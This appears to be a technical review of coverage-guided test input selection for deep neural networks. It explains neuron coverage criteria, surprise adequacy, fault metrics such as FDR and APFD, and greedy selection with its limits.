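# Coverage-guided test case selection for deep learning: goals, methods and limits

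## Choosing which test inputs to label

Coverage-guided test case selection is a technique for choosing which inputs to label when testing a neural network. A team has a trained model and a large collection of inputs, the test pool, but labelling is expensive, so people can label only a fixed number of them, the budget. The technique selects inputs that together exercise as much of the network's internal behaviour as possible, in the hope that inputs which trigger unfamiliar behaviour will also expose more errors.

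Coverage-guided testing comes from ordinary software testing and was first applied to neural networks in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on it. Other methods select the inputs that the model is most likely to get wrong or look for variety in the inputs themselves. A team can also draw inputs at random, which takes one line of code. This is the most important comparison, because a method that finds no more errors than random selection with the same number of labels is not worth using.

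### What a classifier computes

Most of this research deals with classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A deep neural network does this using layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

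The network's last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function rescales these numbers so that they are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number, so if it outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), it predicts the third class. People call these numbers probabilities, although an output of 0.8 does not mean that the network is right 80% of the time.

Each run of the network produces internal activations and output probabilities, neither of which shows whether the answer is correct. The number of neurons reported for a network can also differ between papers. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) lists 42 neurons for LeNet-1, an early digit recogniser, while *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) lists 3,350 for a network of the same name. The counts probably differ because image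 networks apply the same unit at many positions across the picture, and a unit can be counted either once or at every position.

### Labels cost more than computation

Running a trained classifier usually takes little time, but labelling its test inputs can take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 0.45 seconds, using a score computed from the output probabilities. Labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years, according to Feng and colleagues. Medical images need a specialist to label them, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that several annotators typically check one another's labels.

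Running the model on test inputs can also be expensive. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, point to models that run inside flight simulators or on real cars, where every test occupies costly equipment. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar point about large language models, which need expensive computation. In these settings, coverage-guided selection and methods based on output probabilities are somewhat less appealing because, unlike random selection, they have to run the model on the whole pool before choosing anything.

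Most papers take the labelling budget as given, but *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a stopping point. If a label costs c and a discovered fault is worth v, labelling pays for itself as long as the fraction of labels that reveal a fault stays above c/v. If a label costs 1 dollar and a fault is worth 20 dollars, a team should stop once fewer than one label in twenty reveals a fault.

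### The selection task

Given a pool T of test inputs and a labelling budget N, the task is to choose a subset S of T, with exactly N members, that maximises some value V(S).

Trying every subset is infeasible because a pool of 10,000 inputs has about 6.5 × 10^241 subsets of size 100. A worse obstacle is that V(S) usually depends on the labels, which the team obtains only after choosing S. Every method therefore maximises a substitute that it can compute without labels, such as coverage, and the method is only as good as the substitute's link to V(S).

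Prioritisation, one of the tasks closely related to selection, orders the whole pool so that people can label from the top and stop when the money runs out. Li and colleagues note that any ordering yields a selection, since one can take the first N inputs. A selection does not always yield an ordering, because a subset may be good because its members complement one another, in which case none of them naturally comes first.

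Minimisation shrinks an existing test suite while preserving some property of it, so the final size isn't fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues describe DeepReduce, a 2020 method that looks for a small subset with the same neuron coverage as the full set, then adjusts it until the model's outputs on the subset have a similar distribution to those on the full set. Generation makes new inputs, commonly by altering existing ones and keeping the altered versions that raise coverage.

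Papers use these terms differently. Guo and colleagues use "minimisation" for choosing a subset to estimate a model's accuracy, and "selection" for choosing data to retrain on. This report's topic is a small part of the field they survey. They list only five papers that propose a new coverage-guided way to minimise or select from a pool, and six that use coverage as a baseline.

### Four goals, and how they conflict

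The right V depends on what the team wants the labels for. Most of this literature, including *FAST* (2024), defines a fault as an input that the model misclassifies, and a team looking for errors wants S to contain as many faults as possible. It may care more about the variety of faults than the number, because fifty copies of one mistake teach little more than five. A team about to deploy the model may instead want to estimate its accuracy, in which case the model's accuracy on S should be close to its accuracy on T. *Aries* (2022) likewise divides test selection into finding likely errors and finding a representative sample. A team that plans to retrain the model wants the inputs whose labels will improve it most. Testers should measure that improvement on the rest of the pool, because the retrained model has already been trained on the labels for S.

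Suppose a pool holds 100 digit images and the budget is enough to label ten of them. The model's accuracy on the pool is 90%. It mistakes eight 7s for 1s, one 4 for a 9 and one 3 for an 8.

| The ten chosen inputs | Faults | Kinds of fault | Accuracy on the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the 7s, two correct | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| One fault of each kind, seven correct | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| One of the 7s, nine correct | 1 | 1 | 90% |

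The first subset finds the most faults, the second finds the most kinds of fault, and only the third gives the right accuracy. For retraining, the first subset provides eight examples of a single confusion, while the second provides one example of each of three confusions. It is hard to say which would help more without trying both.

Some of this conflict arises because the tester doesn't know the labels in advance. A tester who did would select all ten faults, and so find the most faults and the most kinds of fault at once. The conflict with accuracy estimation would remain, because a subset made up mostly of faults can't match the fault rate of a pool in which one input in ten is a fault.

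*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict in 22 classification settings covering images, written reviews and Android apps, with budgets of 50 to 200 inputs. One of the 15 methods tested selects inputs by surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training. The distance-based version of this method found the most faults, averaging 105 from an average budget of 125. It also gave the worst estimate of accuracy, off by 73 percentage points, while random selection gave the best, within 2 points. Retraining on the fault-rich subsets made the models slightly less accurate on average.

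The trade-off does not always occur. Asgari and colleagues found that, for models that classify source code, statistical sampling designs made accuracy estimates more robust without systematically reducing failure discovery.

### Measuring success

The plainest measure of error hunting is the fault detection rate, or FDR, as Huang and colleagues define it:

FDR(S) = |misclassified inputs in S| / |S|

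If people label 100 inputs and find that the model got 30 of them wrong, the fault detection rate (FDR) is 30%. A random subset has, on average, an FDR equal to the pool's own error rate, so that rate is the baseline for any reported FDR. The number of faults in the pool can also limit the FDR. One network in the study by Zhang and colleagues classifies 98.68% of 10,000 digits correctly, which leaves 132 faults. With a budget of 200 labels, even a perfect selector could reach an FDR of at most 66%.

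Other papers report the share of all faults in the pool that the labelling uncovered. Shen and colleagues, for example, report that their stopping rule found 65–84% of faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget. This share can differ a good deal from the FDR. A selector that found 100 of those 132 digit faults with its 200 labels would have an FDR of 50% but would have uncovered 76% of the faults.

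Aghababaeyan and colleagues also redefine "fault". They argue that many misclassified inputs share one cause, so counting each separately is misleading. They instead group misclassified images by their visual features and their true and predicted classes, and count each cluster as one fault. Their FDR is the number of clusters found, divided by the budget or the number of clusters in the whole pool, whichever is smaller. In their example, ten chosen inputs include four misclassified ones, one from each of the pool's four clusters. That subset scores 100%, where the plain FDR would be 40%. They prefer it to a subset in which the model misclassifies 70% of the inputs but many of the errors are near-duplicates. *CAFD* (2026) defines FDR the same way. FDRs from these two papers are not comparable with those from Huang and colleagues.

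Zhang and colleagues checked whether the clusters correspond to anything real by retraining models on most of one cluster at a time. On MNIST, accuracy rose by an average of 67 points on the held-out part of that cluster and by 21 points on the others. The clusters seem to capture partly separate causes.

Kinds of fault can be counted without clustering, and with less computation, by treating each pair of true label and wrong predicted label as one fault type. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a 7 that the model classifies as a 1. Ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 fault types, because each true label has nine possible wrong predictions. The count is crude because two 7s misclassified as 1s belong to the same type even if one is smudged and the other is oddly drawn, and because a two-class problem has only two types.

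For orderings the usual score is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Take n inputs of which k are faults, and let o₁, …, o_k be the positions of the faults in the ordering. Then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

With four inputs and faults at positions 1 and 3, this gives 1 − 4/8 + 1/8 = 0.625. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of faults found against the share of inputs labelled, so finding faults earlier raises it. The best possible ordering puts the faults at positions 1 and 2 and scores 0.75, the worst ordering scores 0.25, and random orderings average 0.5.

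The best possible APFD is below 1, so Feng and colleagues rescale it to give the worst ordering 0 and the best 1. On that scale the example scores 0.75 instead of 0.625. Rescaling changes the score less when faults are rare, because the unscaled maximum is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.975 for a pool with 5% faults.

APFD has a serious drawback for a team with a fixed budget because the score also depends on where faults appear after the budget runs out. Suppose there are 100 inputs and ten of them reveal one distinct fault each. An ordering that puts five of these inputs first and the other five last has an APFD of 0.5, no better than random. An ordering that puts all ten at positions 11 to 20 scores 0.85. A team that can label only ten inputs would find five faults with the first ordering and none with the second.

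### Code coverage in ordinary software

Code coverage is the percentage of a program's source code that a set of tests executes. Statement coverage counts the statements that run, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an "if" needs one test in which the condition holds and one in which it fails. A test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs, so every unexecuted line is a known gap in the testing. Programmers rerun their tests after each change to check that nothing has broken, and a large suite can take weeks to finish. Testers therefore run the tests that cover the most code first. This assumes, as Feng and colleagues spell out, that reaching high coverage early means finding faults early. Even full coverage can miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line with values that happen to give the right result.

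Lines of code make poor coverage targets for a neural network. Almost every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image executes nearly all of the program, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights rather than its code. Researchers who wanted a counterpart to code coverage therefore had to use neuron activations as targets.

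## Coverage criteria and the case for covering more

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first such counterpart, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. To compare it with code coverage, they ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malware. For each network, the ten inputs executed every line of the Python code, so a tester relying on code coverage would have stopped there. But the same inputs activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier.

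### The argument for coverage

Random testing is bad at reaching rare behaviour. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular 32-bit number. A random input has about a one in four billion chance of triggering the bug, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. They then imagine a network that classifies pictures as faces or cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to red. Few photographs activate both strongly, so if a clown's red nose causes the network to classify the picture as a car, an ordinary test set probably won't reveal the error.

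The same reasoning extends to the whole network. Its behaviour is spread over neurons that respond to different features of the input, and some combinations of activations lead to wrong answers. A test set that never produces those combinations cannot reveal the errors they cause. A set that leaves much of the network unexercised is therefore inadequate, even if the model gets every input in it right. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) argues that spreading a fixed number of tests across different regions of the input space gives testers a better chance of reaching varied internal states, and so of exposing varied defects.

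The comparison with code is imperfect. A line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas a neuron's output varies continuously. With an activation threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an output of 0.74 counts as uncovered, although it influences the next layer almost as much as it would at 0.76. A wrong answer also comes from many weights acting together, so a single neuron can't contain a bug the way a line of code can. Only experiments can show whether covering more targets exposes more errors, and the answer depends on the targets. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that the link between higher neuron coverage and better tests was an implicit assumption.

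### How coverage adds up

Every criterion in this section has the same basic form. It lists a fixed number of targets and gives a rule for which of them an input x covers. If C(x) is the set of targets that x covers, the coverage of a set S of inputs is

coverage(S) = |union of C(x) over all x in S| / number of targets

To measure coverage, a program runs the network on each input and stores a row of true-or-false values, one per target. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) calls this row a coverage profile. A test set covers a target if any of its inputs has "true" in that position. Storing these rows instead of the activations can cut memory use almost 64-fold.

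*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) lists three properties that any reliable criterion should have: coverage never falls when testers add inputs, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and coverage has a known maximum. Counting the union of what the inputs cover guarantees all three. The first property can mislead experimenters, because adding any inputs at all to a test set will either raise its coverage or leave it unchanged.

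### Criteria that count neurons

Let M be the number of neurons in the network and L the number of layers.

**Neuron activation coverage, NAC(t),** is the usual name for the measure in *DeepXplore*. Its targets are the M neurons, and an input covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds the threshold t. Raising t makes neurons harder to cover. (The survey by Guo and colleagues also lists an unrelated 2024 measure with the same name, which uses the statistical distribution of each neuron's activations.)

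When layers produce outputs on different scales, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs for each input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Ma and colleagues object that this makes the threshold mean different things for different inputs. A neuron's output of 0.3 becomes 0.75 if the layer's outputs for that input range from 0 to 0.4, but 0.1 if they range from 0 to 3. They also object to using one threshold for all neurons, because some neurons have consistently small outputs and would almost never count as active.

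Ma and colleagues instead compare each neuron n's output with its range on the training data, from its lowest output, low(n), to its highest, high(n). Outputs inside this range belong to the neuron's "major function region", and outputs outside it are corner cases. Ma and colleagues expect errors in both and define separate criteria for each.

**k-multisection neuron coverage, KMNC(k),** divides each neuron's range, from low(n) to high(n), into k equal sections. Each section is a target, so there are k × M targets. An input covers a section if the neuron's output falls in it. Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000.

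**Neuron boundary coverage**, NBC(k), has two targets per neuron, one below the training range and one above it, for a total of 2M. An input covers the lower target if the neuron's output is below low(n) − kσ, and the upper target if it is above high(n) + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's training outputs. With k = 0, the boundaries are the neuron's lowest and highest outputs in training.

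**Strong neuron activation coverage, SNAC(k),** keeps only the upper targets, so it has M of them.

**Top-k neuron coverage, TKNC(k),** also uses the M neurons as its targets. An input covers a neuron if that neuron's output is among the k highest in its layer.

Ma and colleagues also count the distinct patterns of top-k neurons that a test set produces across all layers. In VGG-19, another large photograph classifier, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting photographs. A criterion can also be too coarse. If a few inputs cover every target, the criterion gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

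### Three neurons, three inputs

Suppose, for example, that a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and that each had outputs between 0 and 1 during training. The NAC threshold is 0.5, KMNC uses two sections (0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1), and TKNC counts only the most active neuron.

| Input | A | B | C | NAC(0.5) | KMNC(2) | TKNC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
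| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1/3 | 2/6 | 1/3 |
| All three | | | | 3/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

For NAC, x₁ activates A and B, x₂ activates only A, and x₃ activates only C. Together they cover all three neurons.

KMNC has six sections to cover, an upper and a lower one for each neuron. Input x₁ covers the upper sections of A and B and the lower section of C. Input x₂ covers the upper section of A and the lower sections of B and C. Input x₃ covers the lower sections of A and B, but no section of C, because its output of 1.2 for that neuron lies outside the training range. Together, the three inputs cover every section except the upper section of C.

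For TKNC, neuron A is the most active for both x₁ and x₂, and neuron C for x₃. Each input scores 1/3.

These ties follow from how the criteria are defined. Every input has exactly k top neurons in each layer, so every input has the same TKNC. For KMNC, each neuron's output falls into exactly one section unless it leaves the training range, so a single input scores 1/k or slightly less. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny number of inputs leave the range. Ranking a pool by each input's own coverage would therefore leave all inputs tied under TKNC and nearly all tied under KMNC. The few inputs that leave the range would rank last under KMNC, although their activations are the most unusual in the pool. In the example, that input is x₃. The boundary criteria rank it first because it is the only one of the three inputs that covers anything under NBC(0) or SNAC(0).

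Sets of inputs still differ in what they cover. Under each criterion in the table, x₁ and x₃ together cover everything that all three inputs cover, so a team that could label only two inputs would choose that pair.

### Surprise coverage

Counting ignores distance, so NBC(0) treats an activation just above the training maximum the same as one ten times larger. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted a measure that preserved such differences and could rank individual inputs. They record an input's activation trace, α(x), the list of outputs from a chosen set of neurons, often one layer. They compute surprise adequacy by comparing this trace with those of the training data in one of two ways.

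Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, LSA, estimates how common such a trace was in training. Each of the r training inputs contributes a bell-shaped bump K centred on its own trace, and the average height of these bumps at α(x) is the estimated density:

f(x) = (1/r) × sum over i of K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A rare trace has a low density and therefore a high LSA. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compare an input only with training inputs that the model puts in the same class.

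Distance-based surprise adequacy, DSA, works only for classifiers. It takes the distance d₁ from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted class. It then takes the distance d₂ from that training trace to the nearest one with a different predicted class. The score is

DSA(x) = d₁ / d₂

If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 4, the DSA is 0.5. The score rises as an input moves away from its own class, and it rises faster where another class is nearby.

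Surprise coverage turns either score into a coverage criterion. The tester sets an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets, which are the targets. A set of inputs covers a bucket if at least one input has a score in that bucket. For DSA on MNIST, Kim and colleagues used U = 2 and m = 1,000, so an input with a DSA of 0.5 covers bucket 250. The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs.

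Each input has one surprise score, so it can cover only one bucket. With 1,000 buckets, 100 labelled inputs can reach a surprise coverage of at most 10%. Like TKNC, surprise coverage gives every single input within the bound the same coverage, although the inputs can easily be ranked by their surprise scores. Selecting for high surprise therefore means choosing the most unfamiliar inputs, while selecting for high surprise coverage means choosing familiar ones too.

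Surprise coverage is unusual in ignoring the network's structure. Most criteria are still structural, meaning they count parts of the network, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

### Neuron path coverage

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *NPC* that a criterion should reflect how a network reaches its decisions, and that it isn't clear whether activating one more neuron does so. Their neuron path coverage (NPC) starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output for the predicted class and gives each neuron a share of that output as its relevance. In each layer, NPC then selects neurons, from the most relevant down, until their combined share exceeds a chosen fraction of the output. The selected neurons form the input's critical decision path.

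Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training input, group the paths in each predicted class into clusters, and merge each cluster into one "abstract" path. A new input can then be compared with every abstract path of its predicted class, layer by layer. In the structure-based version, SNPC, the comparison is the overlap between the two sets of neurons A and B in that layer:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

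The range from 0 to 1 is divided into m buckets, and each combination of abstract path, layer and bucket is a target. The activation-based version, ANPC, instead finds, for each cluster, the training input whose path is most like the new input's. It measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the abstract path and sorts these distances into buckets up to a bound U.

With ten classes, four clusters per class, five layers and 200 buckets, there are 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 targets. One input can cover at most 4 × 5 = 20 of them.

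Xie and colleagues checked that critical paths affect predictions. In an MNIST network, the critical path contained an average of 12.8% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed 95.8% of the predictions, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.9%. This gives critical paths better support than a bare activation threshold has, but it doesn't show that an input with an unfamiliar path is more likely to cause an error.

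| Criterion | Parameters | Number of targets | Most that one input can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | threshold t | M | M |
| KMNC | k sections per neuron | k × M | M |
| NBC | margin of k standard deviations | 2M | M |
| SNAC | margin of k standard deviations | M | M |
| TKNC | k neurons per layer | M | k × L |
| Surprise coverage | bound U, m buckets | m | 1 |
| NPC | clusters per class, m buckets (ANPC also has a bound U) | classes × clusters × L × m | clusters × L |

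The number of targets differs greatly between criteria. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50, so KMNC has about 94 million targets at k = 1,000, while surprise coverage has 1,000 buckets. Coverage of 40% under one criterion therefore can't be compared with 40% under another.

### The early evidence

Pei and colleagues supported neuron coverage with a small experiment on 200 pairs of MNIST images. Each image activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Neuron coverage thus reflects class variety, but a team could get that variety from the predicted labels alone.

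Most of their other evidence came from generated images. *DeepXplore* alters an image until several networks disagree about it, and can also reward alterations that activate new neurons. In one of three runs on MNIST, this reward raised neuron coverage from 66.7% to 67.8% and the average pixel distance between the altered images and their originals from 194.6 to 253.2, but reduced the number of disagreements from 789 to 680. Pei and colleagues accept fewer disagreements in exchange for more diverse ones, but they measure diversity by distance from the original image, which can be large even if every image is altered in the same way.

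*DeepTest* (2017) applied neuron coverage to self-driving software and found that changes in coverage correlated with changes in the car's behaviour, such as its steering angle. Combining image transformations doubled coverage on average compared with manual test inputs, so here too the higher coverage came from generating tests, not selecting them.

Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to make a network fail, to the 10,000 MNIST test images and measured the coverage of the combined set. On one network, adding images from the JSMA attack raised SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7% and KMNC (with 10,000 sections) from 39.7% to 52.3%. But adding images cannot lower coverage, and the experiment had no comparison set with 10,000 extra ordinary images. The Carlini-Wagner attack left SNAC at 13.5%, even though its images are also designed to cause errors. Ma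 and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects. They also found that the original neuron coverage hardly changed when they added adversarial images, which was one of their reasons for replacing it.

Kim and colleagues complained that such evaluations showed a correlation with adversarial examples and did not test whether the criteria could guide testing. One of their own experiments had a similar design. As they added five batches of 1,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%. In another experiment, which was much closer to test selection, they ordered the existing test images by surprise and found that the models were less accurate on the more surprising ones. This is good evidence that the surprise score can help find errors in a fixed pool, but little evidence about surprise coverage, which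 gives no preference to high scores.

They also retrained models on samples of 100 images from a pool of adversarial or otherwise altered images. Some samples came from the full range of surprise up to the bound, and others only from the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of it. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations, which Kim and colleagues took as support for retraining on images with diverse surprise values. However, they sampled at random within each range, so the full-range sample was close to a plain random sample of the pool. The experiment shows that leaving out the most surprising images often hurts, but it does not show whether choosing for surprise coverage would beat choosing at random.

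Xie and colleagues avoided the problem of growing test sets by keeping the size fixed. They began with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with images the model misclassified. Both versions of NPC mostly rose with the share of errors. The older criteria were less consistent, and KMNC fell on three of the networks when the errors were adversarial. This is a fairer test than adding images, but selection works in the opposite direction. Xie and colleagues used the labels to set the number of errors in each set and then measured its coverage, whereas a selector must start from coverage. An unusual image that the model classifies correctly can raise coverage as much as one that it gets wrong.

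## How a subset is chosen to maximise coverage

Coverage-guided selection looks for the N inputs in the pool T with the highest combined coverage. With C(x) again standing for the set of targets that input x covers, the task is to

choose S from T, with |S| = N, to maximise |union of C(x) over all x in S|

Choosing a subset to maximise coverage is called the maximum coverage problem. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical methods therefore build a good subset, not necessarily the best one, by adding one input or one batch at a time.

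### Recording what each input covers

The methods that count covered targets all start from coverage profiles, with one true-or-false value per target. A program produces them as follows:

1. For criteria that depend on training ranges, such as KMNC and NBC, run the network on the training data and note each neuron's lowest and highest output.
2. Run the network on a batch of inputs from the pool and record the neurons' outputs.
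3. Apply the criterion's rule to these outputs and write down true or false for each target.
4. Discard the outputs, keep the profiles and go on to the next batch.

Weiss and Tonella work in batches to avoid holding all the raw outputs in memory. Their almost 64-fold memory saving depends on having about one target per neuron, as in NAC, because an output takes up to 64 bits and a true-or-false value takes only one. KMNC with 1,000 sections has 1,000 targets per neuron, so its profiles are larger than the outputs they replace. Huang and colleagues count 35.7 million neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, so a plain KMNC profile of a single image would take about 4.5 gigabytes. Storing only the number of the section that each output falls in reduces this from 1,000 bits per neuron to 10.

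### Total and additional ordering

Total-coverage ordering (CTM) scores each input on its own:

1. Count the true values in each input's profile.
2. Sort the inputs from the highest count to the lowest, placing ties in random order.
3. Take the first N.

Additional-coverage ordering (CAM) takes account of what the earlier choices already cover:

1. Mark every target as uncovered.
2. For each remaining input, count the uncovered targets that it would cover. This is the input's gain.
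3. Choose the input with the largest gain and mark its targets as covered.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N inputs or no remaining input has any gain.

Both orderings come from ordinary software testing. Guo and colleagues list six papers that use coverage for a baseline. All six use some form of additional ordering, and three also use total ordering. Weiss and Tonella point out that under total ordering, the high-coverage inputs ranked first may all cover the same neurons, while an input that reaches neurons no other input has reached may come late because it covers few neurons in total.

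Suppose there are six targets, four inputs and a budget of two.

| Input | Targets covered | Count | Gain once x₁ is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| x₄ | 4, 5 | 2 | 1 |

Total ordering picks x₁ and x₂, which cover four of the six targets. Additional ordering also starts with x₁, but then picks x₃ and covers all six.

If the model misclassifies x₂ and x₄, additional ordering finds neither fault, although its coverage is perfect. Total ordering finds one, and a random pair contains one on average. If the model misclassifies x₁ and x₃ instead, additional ordering finds both. The profiles are identical in the two cases, so additional ordering beats random selection only if faults tend to be among the inputs with large gains.

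### How close greedy selection comes to the best coverage

Additional ordering is a greedy algorithm. At each step it picks the input that adds the most coverage, and it never revises earlier picks, so it can miss the best subset. Suppose input a covers targets 1 to 3, b covers 4 to 6, and c covers 2 to 5. With a budget of two inputs, the greedy method picks c first because it covers four targets, then adds a or b, for a total of five. The best pair is a and b, which cover all six.

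George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this loss has a limit. Their proof relies on two properties of coverage. Adding an input never lowers coverage, and an input's gain can only shrink as the chosen set grows, because other inputs may already have covered some of its targets. The second property is called diminishing returns, or submodularity.

The argument is short. Let OPT be the number of targets that the best N inputs cover, and suppose the greedy method has covered c targets so far. The best N inputs together cover at least OPT − c targets that the greedy method has not yet reached, so at least one of them has a gain of (OPT − c)/N or more. The greedy method picks an input at least as good as that one. Each step therefore closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap, and after N steps

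greedy coverage ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N) × OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT ≈ 0.63 × OPT

Greedy selection guarantees 75% of the best possible coverage for a budget of two tests and 63.4% for a budget of 100. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Total ordering has no comparable guarantee. If the pool contains N near-copies of one image, and each covers slightly more targets than any other input, total ordering will pick all of them. Together they could cover little more than 1/N of the targets that the best N inputs would cover.

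The greedy guarantee applies only to coverage. It does not ensure that the chosen inputs contain any faults, and in the four-input example they contained none.

### Saturation

Additional ordering often reaches the pool's maximum coverage after a few inputs. Feng and colleagues measured how many inputs it needed for the 10,000 MNIST test images and LeNet-5, a digit classifier in which they count 258 neurons.

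| Criterion | Maximum coverage of the pool | Images needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| NAC(0.75) | 84% | 22 |
| SNAC(0) | 14% | 35 |
| NBC(0) | 8% | 38 |
| TKNC(1) | 66% | 86 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 22% | 220 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 53% | 531 |
| KMNC(1,000) | 63% | 8,814 |

With an activation threshold of 0, a single image activated every neuron. A team that could label 200 images and used NAC(0.75) would choose 22 of them by coverage and would have to choose the other 178 (89%) in some other way.

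A larger pool does not necessarily help. After Feng and colleagues added 39,705 adversarial images, NAC(0.75) reached its new maximum with 21 images and TKNC(1) with 96. The number rose a lot for both versions of surprise coverage, to more than 970, because the adversarial images fell into many buckets that the ordinary ones had left empty.

Surprise coverage takes longer to saturate partly because each image covers at most one bucket, so an image's gain is always 1 or 0. Until saturation, additional ordering selects any image that fills a new bucket and ranks all such images equally.

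KMNC is the only criterion in the table that could guide the choice of several thousand images to label, but the later choices depend on very small differences in coverage. There are 258,000 sections, and one image can cover at most 258 of them. The 8,814 images covered about 162,500 sections, an average of 18 new ones each. Late in the ordering, an image could rank ahead of another because it covered one more section.

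### Spending the rest of the budget

A team can fill the remaining places at random. If it chooses 22 images by NAC(0.75) and draws the other 178 at random, it will probably find about as many faults as it would with random selection alone.

Feng and colleagues instead switch to total ordering once coverage is saturated. On the ordinary MNIST images, the APFD scores of total and additional ordering then differ by no more than 0.001 for NAC, NBC and SNAC. This is expected, because the two orderings differ mainly in where they place a few dozen of the 10,000 images. Under these criteria, the APFD score for additional ordering therefore mostly reflects how well the fallback rule orders the images. In the experiments by Weiss and Tonella, who wrote their own code and trained their own networks, the scores of the two orderings differed by up to about nine percentage points.

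Switching to total ordering does not help TKNC, because every input has the same total. Feng and colleagues say that total ordering places ties at random, which should give an APFD of about 0.5. They report 0.023 for TKNC on MNIST, close to the worst possible order, while Weiss and Tonella report 49.75% for TKNC(1) on the same dataset. The first 86 images could not have lowered the score that much, so the remaining images were probably not in random order. When coverage saturates early, the way ties are handled can affect the result more than the criterion does.

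Another option, standard in ordinary software testing, is to reset the coverage record so that all targets count as uncovered, then run additional ordering again on the remaining inputs. If each pass selected about 22 images, a budget of 200 would need roughly nine passes. Later passes may reach a lower maximum, because a target that only one image covers can't be covered again after that image is selected. Resetting allows coverage to guide selection for the whole budget, but it also selects several inputs for each target, which weakens the original reason for avoiding redundant inputs.

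The program can also rank the remaining inputs by a second score, such as an uncertainty score computed from the model's output probabilities. Guo and colleagues recommend research on such combinations. Experiments on them need to report the faults found at each stage separately, because the second score may account for most of the faults found.

### Finer and coarser targets

Criteria with more targets take longer to saturate. *HashC* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes criteria such as NAC and KMNC finer by dividing each neuron's output into intervals, or buckets, and using combinations of buckets across neurons as targets. Like additional ordering, it selects inputs greedily, picking those that add the most new combinations.

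Combination coverage is difficult to compute because there are so many combinations. A network with 258 neurons has 33,153 pairs of neurons and about 2.8 million triples, even before counting the buckets. HashC uses a hash function to turn a pattern of any length into a short code. The same pattern always gets the same code, so a program can check whether a pattern is new by looking up its code. According to Sun and colleagues, this cuts the time for combination coverage from polynomial to linear.

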